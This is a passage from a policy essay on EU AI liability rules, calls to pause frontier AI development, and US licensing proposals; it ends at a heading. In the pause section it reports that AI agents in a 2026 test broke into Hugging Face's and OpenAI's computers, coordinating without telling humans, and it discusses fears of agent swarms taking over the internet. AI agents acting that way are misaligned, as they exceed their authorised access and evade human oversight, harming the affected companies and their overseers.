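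The Commission's stated reason also matches what governments had been saying in private for months. In October 2024, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) described the proposal's future as hanging by a thread. American officials could have pressed the Commission before the speech, and internal documents might show that they did, but the proposal had few defenders left by then.

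### What industry and consumer groups wanted

Voss instead told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had "caved" and that the explanation "likely" lay with lobbyists who saw any liability rules as an existential threat. He predicted "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" in an interview with Euronews (Kroet, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*).

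Industry wanted the directive withdrawn. Tech lobbyists argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already dealt with the problem, and CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, had called for withdrawal if the proposal added nothing to existing law. Consumer groups wanted the additional rules, and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission after the announcement to ask for a strong liability framework.

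But this does not show that lobbying decided the outcome. Businesses had already won their main argument in 2022, when the Commission rejected strict liability and a full reversal of the burden of proof, and the proposal still failed. Many of the governments' objections were also the kind that justice ministries raise. Lithuania, for example, complained that the disclosure rules interfered with its civil procedure, a concern unlikely to have come from technology companies. Denmark's concern about costs for companies whose systems were not high-risk was closer to industry's own. Companies could have lobbied national governments as well as EU institutions, but Voss's accusation remains an inference.

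Voss's claim about who benefits from the withdrawal is only partly convincing. Withdrawal helps any company that victims might sue, and the largest AI companies are obvious targets. He also argued that 27 different legal systems would suffocate European start-ups, but the directive would have left most of those differences in place. It did not define the standard of proof, and it would have let member states keep rules more generous to victims. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes, I think rightly, that victims lost more from the withdrawal than businesses did.

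### From trust to simplification

In 2022 the Commission presented liability rules as good for business. It argued that clear rules would make people trust AI and companies more willing to use it, and estimated that this would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025. Competitiveness was therefore part of the case for the directive from the beginning, but the Commission later changed its view of how to achieve it.

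The change began before the Paris summit. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered a report on European competitiveness that criticised the burden of EU tech regulation. A new Commission, still under von der Leyen, took office in December, and on 29 January 2025 it published a "Competitiveness Compass" in which it promised to cut red tape. The Commission's work programme, published two weeks later, was subtitled *A Bolder, Simpler, Faster Union*. Von der Leyen told the Paris summit that "we have to cut red tape".

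The framing shifted before the decision, so the shift could have influenced it. It probably explains why the Commission withdrew the directive instead of leaving it pending. The Commission had left a proposal on electronic privacy pending for eight years before dropping it the same day as the directive. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said that some of the listed proposals had been stuck for many years. That was a poor description of the AI Liability Directive, which was less than two and a half years old and had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act. If the Commission had still wanted the directive, it could reasonably have given Poland and Voss another year. But giving up would have been much harder to justify without the governments' resistance.

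### The failed rescue

Šefčovič called the list an invitation to debate and said that the Commission might keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council promised serious work on it. Parliament was divided. In an opinion published in May 2025, its Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Voss's own group, the European People's Party, also opposed the directive. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee questioned Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, at length about the withdrawal, but Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism* suggests that they learned little. She argued that member states would have applied the directive in different ways.

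Accounts of the withdrawal give different dates. The European Commission approved it on 16 July 2025, according to the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, which is presumably why the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page puts the withdrawal in October.

Parliament could still have asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. Euronews reported that on 25 November it voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to challenge the withdrawal of a proposal on technology patents, which the Commission had dropped at the same time. But Parliament had already agreed its position on the patents law and had never voted on the AI Liability Directive. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) show that on 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against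 suing over the directive. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that centre-right opposition was decisive and that progressive members let the matter drop to avoid harming the patents case.

### What claimants have from December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI software, whether or not it is part of a physical device. Victims can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of data. As under the 1985 directive, they have to prove the defect and the causal link but not carelessness. Once a victim sues, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. In some ways, these rules are more generous to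 victims suing manufacturers than the AI Liability Directive would have been.

The revised Product Liability Directive leaves out several kinds of harm, including discrimination, violations of privacy, purely financial losses and damage to property used for business. Parliament's research service had wanted the AI Liability Directive to cover most of these explicitly, according to LexBlog. The Product Liability Directive also lets manufacturers avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when they released the product.

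The patient with the insulin overdose could therefore sue the maker of the dosing system if, say, the system should have refused to run with an uncalibrated sensor. A claim that hospital staff were careless would still depend on national law. In France the patient could ask a court for the hospital's records before suing, but in Lithuania a court can order disclosure only after the case has begun.

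A job applicant whom an AI system rejects unfairly has no claim under the revised directive, because a lost job opportunity is not an injury or damage to property. If the rejection was discriminatory, the applicant can use existing equality law, which in some cases already eases the burden of proof. Peter Craddock, a technology lawyer, told the IAPP that differences between national systems do not usually mean "massive differences in terms of outcome". The AI Act, as amended in 2026, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and to complain to the authorities, but not to compensation.

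## Calls to pause frontier AI development

Supporters of a pause want to act before an AI system does harm, whereas liability rules apply only afterwards. The idea of a pause became famous in March 2023 but had faded from public attention by the end of that year. No government had adopted it, so it had no official status to lose. It returned in 2026 with support from US senators. The heads of several leading AI companies also came to support a slowdown, though not a full halt.

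### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

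During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, audits, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power. The institute stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

The pause would have been hard to enforce as written. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not be sure whether its own next model would exceed the limit. The institute asked for verification but did not say who would inspect the labs, or how.

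The Future of Life Institute named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as leading signatories of its open letter. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, and the letter's web page now shows 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, including one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter's premise.

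No leading lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, but that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within the six months, but that was because large models take a long time to build.

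### What lawmakers did in response

On 17 April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published their own letter. They shared some of the institute's concerns but found some of its language alarmist. Instead of a pause, they promised rules for very powerful general-purpose models in the AI Act and asked Ursula von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI. The final Act included a chapter on such models, and the British government hosted a summit that November, though it's hard to know how much the pause letter contributed to either.

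The nearest thing to a government-imposed halt that spring was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy, not for the reasons behind the calls for a pause. The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, publicly opposed a six-month pause, saying that America's adversaries would not observe it.

### The objections and the replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited in support. The letter's first footnote lists a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four responded that talk of powerful future minds distracted people from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and filling the internet with synthetic text. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability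 instead.

The institute's defenders could reply that the letter also mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and asks for watermarking, audits and liability. That only partly answers the objection, because the pause itself would have applied to future models and left existing products untouched.

Sceptics of catastrophic risk thought the pause would stop useful work for no good reason. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued against it in an online discussion in April 2023. They accepted government regulation of products but not of research. Ng added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be terrible innovation policy.

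The signatories answered that developers could not predict what their next model would be able to do, so waiting for clear evidence of danger might mean waiting until it was too late. This dispute is largely about the burden of proof. LeCun and Ng expected anyone who wanted a halt to show that the danger was real, while the institute expected developers to show that their systems were safe. The institute borrowed its standard from criminal law, and no lab could plausibly have met it in six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

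Others feared that China would catch up during a pause. The usual reply in 2023 was that Chinese labs were well behind and depended on advanced chips that the US had begun to restrict, so the US would lose little of its lead in six months. The institute had also asked for a pause that included all key actors, but it had no plan for getting Chinese labs to join.

A more technical worry was that unused computing capacity would build up. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, and labs keep buying chips during the pause. After six months they could train a model with twice the computation of the last one. They would reach the same scale as without a pause, but in one jump, with no intermediate model to learn from.

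A doubling is small by the standards of the field, so this is a weak objection to a six-month pause, but it becomes much stronger as the pause gets longer. After three years at the same rate, the first new model could use 64 times as much computation. Supporters of a long pause therefore need a way to limit chips or data centres as well as training, or to lift the pause gradually.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also objected in hindsight that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that models were then too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

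That seems too dismissive. The institute proposed using the time to set up regulators, audits and safety protocols, none of which required a dangerous model to study.

### Summits and conditional promises

The heads of the leading labs would endorse the concern as long as doing so committed them to nothing specific. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At the British summit in November, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree on any limit to building them.

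Instead of pausing, companies promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. In both cases, each company judged for itself whether it had reached that point and could rewrite its policy.

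In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its commitment to stop development unilaterally. It now said it would delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The voluntary promise to pause had lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic weakened it because of the same competition that the 2023 signatories had wanted to interrupt.

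Governments had also begun to talk about AI differently. The meeting after Seoul, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and Vance attacked European tech regulation there. The next, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement has gathered more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. Signatories include Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump.

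This version avoided some of the earlier problems by setting no arbitrary end date and by leaving existing products alone, which meant people who liked using chatbots could sign it. But it still depended on someone recognising superintelligence before a company finished building it.

### The return of the idea in summer 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But the US government could act fast when it wanted to. That same month, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to the technology writer Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

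During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They later broke into OpenAI's own computers. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents had organised the attack among themselves without telling any human.

The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

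*Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow AI development but does not ask anyone to use them. The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which allowed people who disagreed about whether to slow down at all to sign the same text. An early copy had 1,171 signatures and a later one had 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. According to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026), Altman also supported pacing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the employees about the problem but said that a solution had to be international and that a bad one could make things worse.

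Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further. On 3 September, his *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) argued for a halt, citing messages that the OpenAI agents had sent each other.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

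The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government help, since competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.
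3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Parekh reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed in public by that evening. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Altman calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" that OpenAI would copy. Altman also thought companies did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

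The companies were unusually united, but the step that was easiest to agree on did not slow anyone down. Evaluators can verify a limit once it exists, but the companies had not yet agreed on any limit to the rate of progress.

Critics had long suspected Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening officials into writing rules that would burden its competitors. Dave Karpf, who was much friendlier to regulation, made a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that the race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not want the industry to police itself.

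The charge of capture is partly plausible, because a slowdown that binds everyone suits whoever is ahead, and a large company can afford compliance costs that a start-up can't. But it fits some of Amodei's positions badly. In a second essay that November, Amodei argued that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points but still considered Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. A company that mainly wanted to control its regulators would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and protection from liability.

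### Trump, Sanders and Congress

Trump opposed the idea. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. This was a blunter version of the 2023 objection about China. His White House still supported some precautions. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in a voluntary accord that month it encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators.

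The day after Trump's speech, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. The ban would be permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until Congress created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department issued safety rules, including a requirement for approval before release.

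The ban is broader than its name suggests. It would cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, modify their own functions or deceive humans. Amodei's essay implies that current models are already capable of serious deception. Read literally, the bill might therefore outlaw products people use every day, and a court or the new department would have to decide how much deception counts.

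Roll Call also reports that industry figures rejected a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser, an ally who runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but favoured a more measured approach.

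The bill had little chance of passing that autumn. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs.

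### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess new models for risk, submit them to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block training or release when a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

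Anthropic had also decided on its own to delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI.

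Amodei argued that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run was very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Using that model, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers carried on with all their other work during the delay.

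The waiting periods would do more:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
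| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The last two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait achieves less than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, but on these estimates even the mandatory version in the second essay would gain about four months.

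All of these figures depend on a speculative model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the results are. A delay can also serve purposes other than postponing dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. But if the estimate is roughly right, the delay also reduced Anthropic's lead by less than Amodei suggested. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News.

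Some critics wanted a real halt. In September the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland argued that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

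A week later Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a prominent Democrat, called for a pause too. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946.

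Combining a halt to new data centres with a ban on chip sales addresses two of the objections from 2023 better than the original letter did. The halt would limit how much unused computing capacity could build up, at least in the US, and the ban would make it harder for China to catch up. But the combination also gives more companies a reason to fight the proposal, including chipmakers and construction firms that have no view on AI safety.

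### The 2023 and 2026 proposals compared

| | 2023 letter | Amodei's plan | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Abilities that outgrow safeguards; use of a new model to build its successor | Any advanced AI, with a ban on superintelligence |
| Length | At least six months | 60 to 90 days before research use; otherwise until safeguards catch up | Until a new department issues rules; the ban is permanent |
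| Verification | Required, but no method given | Outside testing and embedded evaluators | A federal department reviews plans and approves releases |
| Who is bound | All labs, by choice or by government order | Anthropic in part, by choice; other US frontier companies if Congress acts | Developers of advanced AI in the US |
| Main supporters | Researchers and public figures | Heads of leading AI companies, at least in general terms | Progressive members of Congress |

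Verification has improved the most. In 2023, a lab that claimed to have paused could have offered little proof. By November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. An evaluator who can measure such an acceleration is more likely to be able to tell whether a promised slowdown is happening.

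The case for a pause by the US alone has arguably weakened. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a unilateral pause of the length proposed in 2023 could erase most or all of it. This is one reason Lifland wants a deal with China and Amodei prefers small delays that leave the US ahead.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Amodei's explanation is that the technology changed. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and by 2026 they were helping to design their successors and had broken into real companies. This is probably the main reason the idea returned, since Amodei and Sanders, who want very different policies, both cited the Hugging Face incident. But it doesn't explain everything, because the employees' statement is based on the automation of AI research and does not mention the incident.

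Anthropic's position had also changed. In 2023 it was a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause would have kept it in second place or worse. By September 2026 it was ahead. This may help explain why a slowdown seemed pointless to Amodei in 2023 and urgent in 2026. It doesn't show that he is insincere, and Altman and Hassabis agreed to the plan even though their companies were not ahead.

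Politics had changed less than readers might have thought from the headlines. Trump had seen the same events as Sanders and still described AI as a race to win. Democrats had won both houses of Congress a month before Slotkin made her proposal and will take control in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill to pause AI.

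## Licensing of frontier AI developers in the United States

Licensing would let the government stop a particular company or model while most developers carried on, whereas a pause would stop every developer of the most capable models at once. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and that September two senators included one in an outline for legislation. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

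Licensing never got further than testimony and an outline, but a form of it came back in 2026. In June President Trump signed an order that expressly ruled out licensing, yet that same month his officials forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market.

### How a licence would work

Proposals differ, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. A company applies when its model, or a planned training run, passes a threshold of computation or capability.
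2. The regulator or an outside auditor tests whether the model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether its safeguards hold up when users try to get round them. The regulator may also inspect the company's security.
3. The regulator approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as selling only to vetted customers.
4. A company that the regulator turns down can fix the problem and reapply, or go to court. If it releases the model anyway, it faces fines or loses its licence.

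Licensing differs from weaker rules because it lets the government refuse permission. Registration only requires a company to tell the government about a model. Mandatory testing requires the company to let the government examine the model, but the company might still be free to release it if it did badly.

If a company needs a licence only to release a model, it can still train the model and use it internally without one. Such a rule would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

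Supporters of licensing usually model their proposals on existing regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms, supervises those firms under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

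| | Aircraft (FAA) | Drugs (FDA) | Brokers (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The manufacturer, for each design | The company, for each drug | The firm, once |
| What the regulator examines | Design data and flight tests | Clinical trials | Finances, staff and supervision |
| Who produces the evidence | Mostly the manufacturer | Mostly the company | The firm, with regular inspections later |
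| Who decides | FAA | FDA | FINRA, with appeal to the federal agency |
| Powers after approval | Ground the aircraft | Withdraw the drug | Fine, suspend or expel the firm |

Drug approval fits AI worst because clinical trials take years, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Aviation certification adapts faster to small design changes, but it relies on decades of accident investigations from which engineers have learned what to test, and AI has no comparable record. FINRA's approach handles frequent updates best because it supervises the firm and does not approve every product. It would also be the easiest for companies to influence, since they would pay for it.

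The FAA also depends on the companies it regulates. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing employees misled it about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of that plane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would depend on AI companies in the same way.

### Altman's first recommendation

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a fake recording of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before, and that several were impressed.

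John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman first recommended a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He then recommended safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and finally independent audits. He also wanted to exempt small companies and open-source developers whose models fell below the threshold.

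The industry was not united behind him. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Under this approach, a diagnostic system would be regulated because a hospital uses it, but the general model underneath it would not be. But a general model has many possible uses, and requiring approval for particular uses does not stop people who never apply for it, such as someone planning to attack a power station.

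In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, developers would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The framework would also have let people sue AI companies for harm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the licensing plan at a hearing a few days later.

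Two senators from opposite parties and two of the leading companies now supported licensing, at least in outline. But the framework did not define the threshold or the score at which a model would fail, and those details were the most likely to divide its supporters.

### The case against licensing

The most common objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. If an application cost $10 million, to take a hypothetical figure, it would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 50% to the cost of a $20 million model. Altman's answer was to exempt everyone below a threshold. This would protect small firms for a while, but as training gets cheaper, they will reach the same capabilities and need licences too, unless the regulator keeps raising the threshold.

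Licensing is harder to apply to open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and no regulator can recall the copies, so the power to revoke a licence is worth much less. The regulator would have to judge in advance everything that users might turn the model into, and a cautious one would often refuse a licence. Defenders of open models see this as in effect a ban, which would concentrate AI in a few companies and make independent research harder. Supporters of licensing can reply that a dangerous model needs a check before release precisely because nobody can recall it afterwards. Neither side has a good answer for open models from abroad, which an American licence would not cover.

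It was also unclear in 2023 what a regulator would test. Researchers could measure whether a model answered questions about virology, but they did not agree on what score indicated danger. Without an agreed threshold, an agency could only approve every model or refuse some arbitrarily. Altman had proposed standards alongside the agency for this reason. Tests may mature faster once a regulator needs them, which is a reason to fund testing first and grant the power to refuse licenses later.

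A fourth objection became prominent only under Trump. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports critics' fears that the administration would use licensing to censor AI by blocking models it considered "woke", or to extract favours from companies. The risk exists under any president, and the right to appeal to a court reduces it only partly, because a company with a model ready may prefer to give in rather than delay its release.

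### The 2024 roadmap

In May 2024 four senators, led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy after months of forums with company executives, researchers and campaigners. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. The senators did not propose a licensing agency, but they asked Senate committees to work out when requiring an evaluation before deployment would be justified.

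The licensing proposal was partly omitted and partly diluted. The senators did not reject licensing or explain its absence, so the cause is hard to establish. Industry had plenty of access to the forums, but so did people who wanted strict rules. The simplest explanation may be that four senators from two parties had to agree on every line, and they could agree on a research budget more easily than on a new regulator.

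### Altman's two testimonies compared

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) describes largely friendly senators and a hearing about beating China. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), does not mention licences or a new agency. He made the remark about prior approval in his spoken answers.

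| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted mandatory testing | Ted Cruz, a Republican opposed to heavy regulation |
| Approval before release | A new agency should license the most capable models | "Disastrous" |
| Who checks safety | Independent auditors, against official standards | OpenAI, which tests its models "relentlessly" |
| Main danger | Increasingly powerful models without government intervention | An authoritarian version of AI prevailing |
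| Open models | Exempt those below the threshold | OpenAI wants to release "very capable" ones itself |
| What AI needs from government | An agency, standards and audits | "Sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and more infrastructure |

Altman's prepared statement suggests that he had not come to see the models as less dangerous. He was confident that AI would reach roughly human level in many fields before Trump left office, and warned that the same abilities would create new risks. In 2023 he had wanted licences for models above a certain level of capability, and by his own account such models were now much closer. He could have lost faith in regulators, for instance after watching the EU negotiate its AI Act, but he did not make that argument in his statement.

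The political setting had changed. Republicans controlled the Senate, Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI, and the hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman had joined Trump that January to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. He had good reason to talk about China and infrastructure, because so much for him depended on the administration's goodwill.

It is hard to see what could count against self-interest as an explanation, because critics have used it to explain opposite positions. In 2023 they said OpenAI wanted licences to keep rivals out, and in 2025 they said it opposed them to move faster. A narrower version, which is easier to test, is that a company will support an approval requirement while it is distant and oppose it once it might delay a product. OpenAI's record in Europe fits this version. In 2022, when the AI Act was already under negotiation,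 the company lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category.

By June 2026, models were far more capable and the White House was worried about them, so both his beliefs and the political setting should have pushed Altman back towards his original view. Instead, he asked members of Congress to reject mandatory approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cyberattacks and biological weapons. The political setting probably explains why his tone changed in 2025, but self-interest better explains why he did not change back.

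In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Department of Energy would run the tests, and companies that refused would pay at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill left out the independent licensing body from their 2023 framework. It went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

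### Mythos and the order of June 2026

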